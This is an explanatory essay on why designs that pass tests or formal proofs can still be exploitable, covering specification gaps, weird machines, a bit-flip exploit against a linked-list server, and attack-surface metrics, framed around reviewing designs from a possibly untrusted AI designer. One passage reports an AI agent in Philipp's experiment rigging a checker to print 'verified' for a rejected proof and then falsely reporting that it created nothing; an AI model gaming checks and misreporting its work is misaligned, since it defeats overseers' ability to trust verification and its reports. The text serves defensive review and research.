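# Measuring the latent exploitability of designs that pass verification

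## What pass-fail verification certifies and what it leaves open

Pass-fail verification is any check on a design that returns only yes or no. The design can be a program, a chip, a protocol, an access policy or a set of parameters. The check can be a handful of tests or a computer-checked mathematical proof. A yes or no answer is enough for engineers to keep broken designs out of service, but it does not help a reviewer choose between designs that all pass.

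A list of requirements can usually be met in more than one way, so reviewers can expect that the design they see was often chosen from several that would pass. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write both the code and the correctness proofs for 43 software repositories. Some agents avoided algorithms that are hard to verify by writing simpler programs that satisfy the same requirements. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that search for a faster version of an existing program together with a proof that the two are equivalent. The same check accepts every version they find, and the designer decides which of them the reviewer sees.

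Designs that pass the same check can still differ in latent exploitability, which is how easily someone could later turn a design against its owner and how much they would gain. It matters most when the reviewer has no reason to trust the designer, which may be an AI system more capable than the reviewer.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification states what a design must do. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides it into the properties the system must satisfy and the assumptions about its environment, such as the network and the file system. People tend to forget the assumptions, which cause many of the problems.

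A test suite can check a program that should return the largest number in a list by running it on some chosen lists and comparing the results with the right answers. Passing shows only that the program handled those lists correctly. A formal proof is a logical argument that the output meets the specification for every possible list, written so that another program, the verifier, can check it. But the proof establishes only what the specification states. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it, and the verifier accepts the proof.

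A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want, and an exploit is the input or procedure that does it. Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any data under one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attack on the library over a weekend. The vulnerability was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which took the size given in the file's header and asked for that much memory without checking it. The exploit is a 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes, and opening it crashes the program. The theorem about compression is still true, since nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

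A passed proof establishes that the stated property holds in the stated model, provided the tools that checked it work. *Pre-QED* (2026), for example, takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a small program that developers already use to test a software library with random inputs. The proof shows that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, whatever the operating system does within the model. Testing could not show this, but the result covers only the calls that the harness makes. A program that ends normally with a wrong answer also passes unless an assertion in the harness catches it.

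### Three gaps, and the flaws found in them

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs that verification had missed in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems are research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers read the code and documentation, ran the systems with faulty network and disk behavior, checked whether each bug they found in one system also appeared in the other two, and took the results to the developers. They found 16 bugs, of which two were in specifications, 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and three were in the verification tools.

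The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same kind contained 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against a direct comparison because the unverified systems were large products with many users, but the proofs were clearly effective for the parts they covered. The 16 bugs lie in three gaps: properties nobody specified, an environment the model omits or describes incorrectly, and trusted components outside the proof.

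Fonseca and colleagues deliberately broke IronFleet to show what can happen when a specification omits a needed property. A server like IronFleet's has to carry out each request exactly once, even when the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers removed the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not count it as a bug.

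*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a more worrying version. Philipp's agents built a verified checker whose theorem is, in effect, that any proof the checker accepts has a true conclusion. A checker could satisfy this theorem and still reject valid proofs whenever the input contains a hidden trigger, or copy everything it reads to an extra output channel. These would be backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that only someone with secret knowledge can use, and they would pass every automatic check in Philipp's system. Philipp did not build them; the argument follows from the wording of the theorem.

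A proof can also cover almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the samples, but only 1.9 percent of the accepted samples had a proof that referred to anything defined in a separate specification. That figure excludes sensible conditions written directly into the program, so a fairer number is probably the 5.3 percent that stated any condition on the result. With the researchers' own method, which forces a link to the specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed tests that the AI had not seen.

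Ordinary security incidents follow the same pattern. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) reviewed 81 candidate incidents, in products from Windows to cloud services, and excluded six that had no format check at the point of entry. It then looked for cases where the input passed the format check and the attack relied on a security property that the check never established. Because the review selected for such attacks, it shows that they recur across very different products but not how common they are.

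Some assumptions about the environment were wrong. Verdi's developers assumed that one network read returns a whole request, but a read sometimes returned only part of one, and the server crashed. Chapar's algorithms relied on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can drop or repeat messages. Another Verdi crash happened in code that a tool had generated from the verified source. A function ran out of stack memory when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the model did not include stack memory.

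Programmers write cryptographic code so that its running time does not depend on the secret key, since an attacker could otherwise learn the key by timing the code. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, notes that a sophisticated compiler can undo this protection, and that the proofs for the libcrux library do not cover timing in the compiled program.

Every proof also depends on components that are assumed to be correct, including the verifier, the compiler and the code that runs the finished program. IronFleet's build tool misinterpreted the verifier's output after a crash and reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. Running lean-zip 105 million times on generated inputs revealed no memory errors in the library's own code but one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on.

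Lean's kernel, the small core that checks its proofs, has had its own failures. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved. Three days later someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) records that it passed both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another false proof that Lean marked as checked. People trying to write correct proofs are unlikely to hit such a bug by chance, so these failures are no reason to doubt their work. For proofs from possibly dishonest sources, Lean recommends a separate tool that the July bug did not affect, and a reviewer who doesn't trust the designer should use it.

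A 2026 dispute shows these gaps in software that people rely on. Bhargavan wrote for Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, that all the library's known bugs were in its unverified parts. HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, had a similar record, with two specification errors in nine years and more frequent bugs in a small body of unverified support code. Symbolic Software, a security firm that had reported flaws in Cryspen's libraries a week before, replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), where "CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen. The reply listed two formulas that were wrong in libcrux's specification but right in the program, and a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. The default build accepted the lemma without checking it, although the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

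*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), from the same firm, later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi is a party to the dispute, but the proportions are close to those of 2017. Both sides can be right about the three errors the firm raised in its reply. Bhargavan was talking about the code that runs, and the errors were in the specification and proofs. They did not make the code compute anything wrong, but they left it with less support than the documentation stated. A reviewer who receives a "verified" design should therefore ask which proofs the build ran.

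### AI-written software in 2026

These gaps mattered less when verified software was rare and small teams of specialists spent years on each system. AI agents now produce much more of it. Philipp's agents wrote about 45,000 lines of proof-assistant theories and 87,000 lines of Rust, a systems programming language, for three verified checkers. A human stated the intent and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) reports AI-written correctness proofs for cryptographic code already in production. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026 completed only 27 of their 43 repositories. Even so, nobody is going to read 13 million lines, and a reviewer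 who cannot read the design has to rely on the check alone.

Most software has no proof of correctness and is checked by a test suite instead. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows how far one person can now go relying on tests. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was 535,496 lines of code written in the language Zig. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, supervised about 64 copies of its Claude model at a time as they translated the whole program into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

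Other copies of Claude reviewed every change, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner also read much of the code, but the condition for merging it was that the entire test suite passed on all platforms. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks, and the team skipped or deleted none of them. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, but it also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since repaired. One regression came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig runs it in every build, but Rust drops it from the release build, so a feature that worked for developers broke for users.

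### Accidental and chosen weaknesses

As far as anyone can tell, Bun's 19 regressions were accidents, as were nearly all the flaws described above. Tests and proofs catch some accidental flaws, and where the rest are depends on programmers' habits rather than anyone's plan. Fonseca and colleagues explain in these terms why the proved protocols held up so well. For a verified component to violate a specified property, developers must make one mistake in the program and an independent one in the specification or verifier that happens to hide the first, and such pairs of mistakes are rare.

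The protection is much weaker against a designer who chooses the weakness. Such a designer can read the specification, find what it leaves open and put the weakness there, so no second mistake is needed. A designer that also writes the specification can leave a gap that fits the weakness. The figures of 11 in 16 and nine in 13 are therefore useful for deciding where to look for mistakes, but are a poor guide to where a deliberate weakness would be.

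Finding what verification leaves open also takes little skill. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and reruns the verifier. When run on the right functions in IronFleet, it rediscovered the removal of the exactly-once safeguard after an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third.

Philipp instructed several AI agents to slip a defect past the system's checks, and most refused or stopped. One altered the function that prints the checker's verdict so that, under a certain setting, it printed "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected. The altered program passed verification and the test suites, and in its final report the agent said it had created nothing. Philipp fixed that weakness, and also protects each specification after review so that the agents that write the program cannot quietly weaken it.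 Within its limits, this protection keeps a designer from rewriting the requirements, but the designer can still use whatever the requirements already allow. In the project's ordinary work, agents also repeatedly submitted faulty results that had passed their own checks, and Philipp says these data do not separate honest error from gaming.

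## Defining exploitability for a design with no known flaw

Security teams use exploitability metrics to rate known vulnerabilities. The metrics in *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) include whether a working exploit is public, how soon one is likely to appear and how difficult the vulnerability is to exploit. A design that has passed every check has no known vulnerability to rate, so its reviewer needs a definition of exploitability that doesn't depend on one. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives such a definition for programs, and later work builds on it.

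### Intended machines and weird machines

Dullien starts from the program that the programmer meant to write. Because a real computer has finite memory, any program can in principle be described as a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with arrows showing how each input leads from one state to another. The machine the programmer had in mind, called the intended finite-state machine, is free of bugs by definition. It also has security properties, such as that nobody can obtain a stored secret without its password. The actual program is an emulator, which makes a general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine.

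A computer can be in far more states than the intended machine has. Dullien sorts them into three kinds:

- A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step. The computer always goes on to the intended next state, whatever input arrives, and prints nothing on the way.
- A *weird* state is any other state.

Computers enter weird states because of programming mistakes, hardware faults that change bits in memory, or errors in storing and copying the program. The program usually cannot detect this, so it keeps applying its normal steps to data the programmer never planned for. Each new input triggers another step, so someone who chooses the inputs carefully can steer the computer from one weird state to the next.

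Dullien treats exploitation as a kind of programming. The attacker's inputs are the program, and the steps of the original code, applied to weird states, are the instructions. The resulting computing device is called the weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. The attacker brings the computer to a suitable sane state, moves it from there into a weird state, and programs the weird machine until a security property breaks.

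Nobody designed the weird machine, so its instructions are usually awkward, and an attacker has to find out what they do. Its computational power is also unknown in advance, although Dullien expects more complex programs to give attackers more to work with.

### One specification, two programs

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Passwords and secrets are both nonzero 32-bit numbers. Each request is also a password-secret pair. If the password is new and there is room, the server stores the pair. If the password is already stored, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the stored pair. Otherwise it prints 0.

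The security property takes the form of a game. An attacker sends some requests, a defender stores a random pair, and the attacker sends more requests. After *n* requests in total, the chance that the attacker has obtained the defender's secret should be at most *n*/2³², which is no better than guessing. (2³² is about 4.3 billion.)

Dullien wrote two programs for this server. One uses a flat array of 5,000 slots, with two memory cells each, and searches it from the beginning every time. The other uses two linked lists, one for the records in use and one for the free records. Each record takes three cells, for the password, the secret and a link, which is the address of the next record. The second program is more efficient because it does not have to search every slot.

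After the defender has stored the pair, the attacker may also stop the program once, at any point, flip a single bit anywhere in memory except the first seven cells, and let the program continue. Few real attackers can flip a bit this precisely. Dullien chose such a strong attacker because a program that resists it also resists weaker ones.

The linked-list program does not resist. The attack goes as follows:

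1. The attacker stores three pairs, and the defender's pair goes into the next record.
2. The attacker deletes two of the three pairs and stores two new ones in their place, which puts the links in the order the attack needs. The program is still in a sane state.
3. The attacker flips one bit in a link, changing the address from 6 to 7. The program now reads one of the attacker's own records starting one cell too late.
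4. The attacker sends the secret from that record as if it were a password. The program finds a match, prints the next cell and deletes the supposed record. Deleting a record means writing the address of the first free record, which is 12, into its link cell. That cell holds the defender's password.
5. The defender's secret now has the password 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the secret.

| Memory cell | What it holds | How the program reads it after the flip |
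|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Skips it |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | As a password |
| 8 | Link to another record | As a secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | As a link |

The attack takes nine requests and one flip, with no guessing. The program runs its instructions in a permitted order throughout, so defenses that check only that order would not stop it.

### Why the flip gains little against the flat array

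For the flat array, Dullien proves that an attacker without the bit flip can imitate an attacker who has it, using at most 10,000 extra requests. The proof covers every effect a single flip can have on a stored pair.

Most flips change one bit of a password or a secret and leave the program in a sane state. An attacker who knows the password could get the same result with ordinary requests, by retrieving the secret and storing the altered pair. To put the altered pair in the same slot as before, the attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and empty them again, which takes up to 9,998 extra requests. An attacker who doesn't know the password gains nothing from the flip, because they don't know the altered password either.

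A flip leads to a weird state if it gives two slots the same password or leaves a password with the secret 0. The program stays in that state until someone uses the affected password, and then it returns to a sane state. Anything it prints along the way is also available to an attacker without the flip. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), a set of slides on the same example, also covers flips in empty slots, which the paper's list leaves out. These flips are harmless too, because the program either prints 0 or treats the slot as empty and overwrites it.

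An attacker with *n* requests and a flip therefore does no better than one with *n* + 10,000 requests and no flip, whose chance of success is at most (*n* + 10,000)/2³². Dullien draws the slightly stronger conclusion that the flip cannot double the attacker's chance. The argument supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 requests, because in shorter ones the extra requests outnumber the original ones. The weaker bound still separates the two programs, but it assumes that the flat-array program is secure without a flip.

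No functional test can distinguish the two programs, because both answer every sequence of requests correctly. Proofs of correctness would not distinguish them either, because they would show that no request can lead to a weird state, while the programs differ in what happens once something else has caused one. In the slides, Dullien calls correctness and non-exploitability "orthogonal concepts". A speed test would distinguish the programs, but the exploitable one would score better. The AI agents described earlier, which look for faster programs together with proofs of equivalence, could replace the flat array with linked lists and pass.

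### What a score could measure

One candidate definition is the least money, time or access an attacker needs to break a given security property. For the linked lists, this minimum is at most nine requests and one flip. For the flat array, an attacker with a flip still needs about two billion requests for an even chance of success.

Any attack a reviewer finds sets only an upper limit on this cost, because a cheaper one may exist. Imperial College London's *Adversarial Logic* describes a method for proving that an attack exists. The method raises no false alarms but can miss attacks, so finding none does not show that the design is safe.

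The cost also falls as attackers improve. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like Dullien's. A bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let a user change individual bits in a limited range of memory. Starting from a bug report, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to use a single wrong bit to take full control of the machine. This took half a day and cost under $1,000. Developers had already fixed the bug, and the attack needed a permission that most hardened machines withhold.

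A reviewer can also measure how much an attacker gains from one further fault, such as a flipped bit or a skipped instruction. This suits a design with no known flaw, because the reviewer assumes a fault instead of having to find one. With nine requests and no flipped bit, the attacker's chance of success against either of Dullien's programs is at most about 1 in 477 million. One flipped bit makes success certain against the program that uses linked lists, but raises the chance to at most about 1 in 429,000 against the program that uses a flat array.

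*Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) defines the fault budget as the number of faults an attacker may cause in one run. Reviewers can increase this budget step by step and see what an attacker can do at each level. Bardin, Ducousso and Potet (2023), in *Adversarial reachability for program-level security analysis*, do this with a program analysis that handles up to 10 faults, whereas earlier methods ran out of time at three. They found an attack that an earlier patch had not mentioned in a well-tested bootloader, the program that starts a device.

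Protection that is strong at a budget of zero faults can weaken quickly as the budget grows. CHERI is a processor design that attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, so that software cannot reach beyond them. Most of the attacks in *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) needed only one or two faults. CHERI still makes attacks harder, especially for an attacker who can cause faults only by running software.

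### When the designer is the attacker

Both quantities depend on who attacks. An outsider has to discover what the weird machine's instructions do, while a designer can work this out in advance and shape the program to make them convenient. In a 2008 presentation, the security company Veracode quoted a US Defense Science Board report on why a capable attacker might plant a vulnerability, which is that someone may fix an accidental flaw before the attacker needs it. A program that is hard for outsiders to attack can therefore take its designer almost no effort, and a reviewer who doesn't trust the designer should use the designer's effort as the measure.

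An untrusted designer also complicates the definition of a flaw. Dullien's intended machine is what the programmer wants, which may differ from what the owner wants. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) replaces the intended machine with the program's source code. Under this definition, an attack is an exploit if it makes the compiled program behave in a way the source program cannot.

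This definition covers some attacks that Dullien's misses, such as an unintended move from one sane state to another. It also covers timing leaks. In one of the paper's examples, a password checker stops at the first wrong character, so an attacker who times it can find the password one character at a time. But the definition takes the source code as the standard of security. Paykin and colleagues acknowledge that a program that openly stores passwords in plain text has no exploits in their sense. A weakness that a designer wrote into the source code would not count either.

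Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, distinguish the machine the developer intends from the one the user expects, the one that runs, and the one an analyst reconstructs by studying the system. A backdoor is present in the machine the developer intends and the one that runs, but not in the one the user expects. A reviewer should therefore measure a design against the user's expectations.

Thomas and Francillon also examined 11 real backdoors and found that all were plainly deliberate. One router, for example, skipped the login for any browser that identified itself with a certain string. But these backdoors had all been detected, and obvious ones are easier to detect. A developer can also plant something that looks like an ordinary bug, and Thomas and Francillon accept that no technical examination can distinguish it from an accident. A useful score should not depend on intent, since a weakness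 gives the same leverage to someone who knows about it whether it was planted or accidental.

### Predictive and bounding scores

A score is a number computed from a design as a proxy for its latent exploitability. A predictive score correlates with exploitability across designs that nobody has tuned to the score. Program length might be predictive. Dullien's flat-array program has 45 lines and the linked-list program has 66, so length ranks this pair correctly. Attack surface, the entry and exit points an attacker could use, probably wouldn't distinguish them, since both accept the same requests.

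A bounding score guarantees that a low value means low exploitability, whoever made the design. If a design *d* has score *S*(*d*) and exploitability *E*(*d*), then *E*(*d*) ≤ *f*(*S*(*d*)), where *f* is small when the score is low. This bound holds for every design, whereas a correlation can have exceptions.

Reviewers of an untrusted designer need a bounding score because the designer chooses which design they see. A predictive score relies on a correlation across the designs that people usually write. Even if 999 in 1,000 short programs are safe, a designer who wants a weakness can submit the unsafe one, and can search for it if they know the score. Predictive scores can still help reviewers decide where to look for accidental flaws, but they are weak grounds for accepting a design.

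A score that rates every design as dangerous meets the definition and its guarantee, but it isn't useful because a reviewer could never accept any design. Some designs that do the job must score low, though they may be slower, as the flat array is. The guarantee also holds only for a particular kind of attacker and security property, and it may not hold for a whole system even if it holds for each part. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) describes pairs of processing stages that are correct separately but form a weird machine when one feeds the other.

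A similar distinction applies to defenses. Carlini and colleagues expect that defenses which mainly make attacks tedious will weaken, because AI models get through tedious steps quickly, while hard barriers will remain important. A record of human attackers giving up is therefore only predictive evidence. Carlini and colleagues count randomizing the kernel's location in memory as a hard barrier, but the model repeatedly got around it by using a second vulnerability to find the location. Dullien had already doubted that more randomization would help much against attackers who can read memory, and preferred defenses that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program.

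### Why claims of non-exploitability usually fail

Assigning a low bounding score means claiming that no low-effort attack exists, and experts have often been wrong about such claims. Dullien gives examples from the Sendmail mail server, the Apache web server and memory chips in which hardware faults flip random bits. In each case, much of the field believed that attackers could not exploit the corrupted memory, until someone demonstrated that they could.

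Dullien argues that a vulnerability creates a computer that nobody has programmed before. To show that the vulnerability is harmless, an expert has to show that no program for this computer breaks a security property, although the only way to learn its instructions may be to try them. There are often many ways into a weird state, and the argument has to cover all of them and everything that could follow.

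Recent cases fit this explanation. Carlini and colleagues write that, from the source code, they might have judged one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system unexploitable because of a standard protection. When the model tried to exploit the flaw, they found that the protection did not cover that piece of code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher who, with another expert, had dismissed a plan for attacking a web browser's JavaScript engine as too complex. Mythos Preview then carried out the plan.

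Some researchers go further and treat weird machines as unavoidable. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) argues this for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. According to the paper, any version that stores sessions, does arithmetic, checks conditions and loops over messages allows computation that the designers did not intend.

The flat-array program also has storage, arithmetic, conditions and a loop, and a flip can put it into weird states, but Dullien could still prove that the attacker gains almost nothing. Unintended computation matters only if it can break a security property. Dullien therefore objects to papers that measure an attack's power by showing that it can carry out any computation.

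The proof behind the counterexample covers only a 45-line program, one bit flip and one security property. It works because Dullien could list every state that a flip leads to. Linked data structures make those states much harder to list, since one changed address can alter how the program reads everything after it. Dullien leaves open which other data structures can resist corrupted memory and how much they would slow a program down.

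## Measuring the attack surface

A reviewer can begin by measuring a design's attack surface, which consists of the methods, channels and stored data through which an attacker can send data into the system or get data out of it. A method is a function in the program's code, and a channel is a means of connecting to the program, such as a network port. A large surface gives attackers more places to look for flaws and more ways to use them, though it is not itself a flaw. Reviewers can measure the surface before anyone has found a flaw, so the measurement suits designs that have passed every check.

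### Counting the features of Windows

In the early 2000s, Microsoft's security staff wanted to know how much more secure the next version of a product was than the current one. The academics they asked did not know how to work this out, according to *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003). Howard, a security manager at the company, settled for the narrower question of how many features in the product attackers could try to exploit.

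Howard's group used old vulnerabilities to list 17 Windows features that attackers often used. These include open sockets (endpoints for network connections), background services, guest accounts and files that anyone may change. Each feature has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one, and the score is the sum of the weights of everything present on the machine. The score later became known as the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

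Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. Installing Microsoft's web server raised the score of Windows NT 4 from 316.9 to 597.9, but it raised the score of Windows Server 2003, for which Microsoft had redesigned the web server, only from 173.9 to 188.8. Howard advised leaving rarely used features switched off, because nobody can attack a feature that is not running, even if it turns out to have flaws.

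Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, extended the list to 20 features and published the weights. An open socket counts 1.0. A service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. In one of their examples, a server can either open several hundred sockets when it starts or open each one only when a logged-in user needs it. A functional test could accept both designs. The first is simpler and responds faster, but its score is much higher.

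As a check, they applied Microsoft's security checklists to two older systems. The score fell from 598.3 to 395.4 for Windows NT 4 with its web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000. Machines set up this way had escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server.

The total is hard to interpret because it adds unlike things. A system with 50 open sockets and no web handlers (the components that answer web requests) gets 50 points for these two features, as does a system with 50 web handlers and no sockets, although the two need different defenses. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend comparing one kind of feature at a time. They also warn against comparing Windows with Linux, since attackers use different features of each. For a new kind of program, a reviewer also has no past attacks from which to draw up a list.

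### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a method that does not need a history of attacks. Its best-known version is their paper *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), which builds on two reports from 2007. In one of these, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, define the surface relative to an environment that contains an attacker, a store of shared data and other systems. It has three parts:

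- *Entry and exit points* are the methods that receive data from the environment or send data to it. A direct entry point takes data straight from a user, a file or another system. An indirect entry point gets it from another method of the same program, as when a web server's login page passes a password to the method that checks it.
- *Channels* are the means by which users and other systems connect, such as network sockets.
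- *Untrusted data items* are stored data, such as files, cookies and database records, that the system shares with its users and that a direct entry or exit point reads or writes.

Some of these resources are more useful to an attacker than others, so each gets a ratio of damage potential to effort. An attacker who takes control of a method gains its privilege, meaning what it may read, change or run, so privilege is the estimate of damage. The estimate of effort is the access rights the attacker needs to reach the method. The highest ratio goes to a method that anyone can reach without logging in and that runs as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine. For channels and data items, the damage depends on the protocol or the type of data, and the effort again depends on access rights.

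Let *M* be the set of entry and exit points, *C* the channels and *I* the untrusted data items, and let *r*(*x*) be the ratio for a resource *x*. The measurement is a triple of sums:

(Σ *r*(*m*) for *m* in *M*, Σ *r*(*c*) for *c* in *C*, Σ *r*(*i*) for *i* in *I*)

Keeping the three sums separate avoids adding sockets to files. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, computed them for programs written in C as follows:

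1. They listed the C library functions that bring data into a program or send it out. Any method that calls one of these functions is a direct entry or exit point.
2. They marked the places in the code where the program changes its privilege and where it checks the user's login. Methods that run before the login check are open to everyone.
3. They ran the default installation and recorded which channels it opened and which files it used.
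4. They assigned numbers to the privileges and access rights, calculated the ratios and added them up.

A method that runs with several combinations of privilege and access rights counts once for each. The results are probably too low, because the researchers had no tool that could find every indirect entry and exit point. Watching a program run can also miss channels and files that it uses only in unusual circumstances.

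### Two mail servers compared

The researchers applied this procedure to Courier and Cyrus, two open-source mail servers with about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code. Root scores 5 for damage, and an ordinary logged-in user scores 3. Cyrus runs under a special account, cyrus, which scores 4 because it can read every user's mail. Administrator access scores 4 for effort, an ordinary login scores 3, and anonymous access or no login scores 1.

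| Server | Privilege of the methods | Access needed | Direct entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | none | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root | login | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | logged-in user | login | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | none | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | anonymous login | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | login | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
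| Cyrus | cyrus | administrator | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |

In the 2011 paper, the sum for Courier's methods is 45 × (5/1) + 31 × (5/3) + 141 × (3/3) = 417.67. The same calculation for Cyrus gives 343.00.

Courier and Cyrus both listen on two network ports and one local socket, and Cyrus opens a third port where users can edit their mail filters. Each network port counts as 1, and the local socket counts as 1/4 because an attacker needs an account on the machine to use it. For stored data, the ratio is highest for files that anyone can read or change. Courier has 53 such entries and Cyrus has 50, counting read and write access separately.

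| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 417.67 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 343.00 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Cyrus scores lower on methods and data, but Courier scores lower on channels. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice between them to whoever knows how the server will be used. Someone worried about attackers gaining higher privileges should prefer Cyrus, and someone worried about open ports should prefer Courier.

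The ranking can change even within the methods column. The entry and exit points that an attacker without an account can use contribute 225 to Courier's score and 264 to Cyrus's. Cyrus has the lower total only because the total includes methods that require an account. If the owner turns off anonymous login, Cyrus's 264 falls to 132, which is lower than Courier's figure. A reviewer should therefore decide which attackers matter, and how the owner will configure the system, before calculating a total.

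### When a larger surface means more attacks

Manadhata and colleagues call one attack surface larger than another if it contains every entry point, exit point, channel and data item of the other and at least one more. They also proved that if system A has a larger attack surface than system B and everything else is equal, then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks.

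The proof is that any sequence of events that can happen in B can also happen in A, because A has all of B's methods and they work in the same way. At least one possible sequence in A uses the additional method, so it cannot happen in B. A second theorem covers two systems with the same resources. If one resource allows more damage or takes less effort in A than in B, then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A.

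Under this definition, a potential attack is any sequence of events in which data enters or leaves the system, including ordinary use. The theorem is therefore about opportunities for attack and does not establish how many would succeed.

The theorem also requires the two systems to be identical apart from the additional resources. A new version of a program can meet this condition if its developers add a feature without changing anything else, but two independently made designs rarely do. Courier and Cyrus have different code, and neither server's set of methods contains the other's. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and the numerical comparison between them rests only on the weights.

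The sums can also conflict with common sense. In an example from the same report, one system has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first scores higher, although it seems safer. The researchers do not expect such extremes in comparisons of similar systems. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but an untrusted designer could create one on purpose.

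### Evidence for the measure

Manadhata and colleagues tested the factors in the score against Microsoft's security bulletins, which describe vulnerabilities and rate their severity. They took 202 observations from 110 bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Severity ratings tended to be higher for vulnerabilities in methods with higher privilege and lower for those that required more access rights.

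This is weak support. Nearly every software vulnerability is in some method, so 202 out of 202 is no surprise. Microsoft bases its ratings on the harm to users and the difficulty of the attack, which the ratio also estimates. The result therefore shows that the ratio's inputs agree with Microsoft's judgment, but not whether they predict real attacks.

The researchers also surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Nineteen agreed that the measure should include methods, 19 agreed on channels and 17 on data. Fourteen accepted that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and four disagreed. Only nine thought a channel's protocol indicates the possible damage, and only nine thought a data item's type does. Some of the doubters argued that the damage depends on the method that processes the data.

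Patches, the corrections that developers issue for known vulnerabilities, allow a more direct test. If the measure tracks security, a patch should usually lower the score. In the 2011 paper, Manadhata and Wing found that 8 of 12 relevant patches for the Firefox browser lowered it, as did 7 of 10 for the file server ProFTPD. These samples are small. If each patch had an even chance of lowering the score, results at least this good would occur about 19 percent of the time for Firefox and 17 percent for ProFTPD.

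The larger limitation is that only 12 of the 48 Firefox patches counted as relevant. The score stays the same when a patch corrects an error inside a method without changing the method's inputs, outputs, privilege or access rights, so two designs that differ only in such an error have equal scores.

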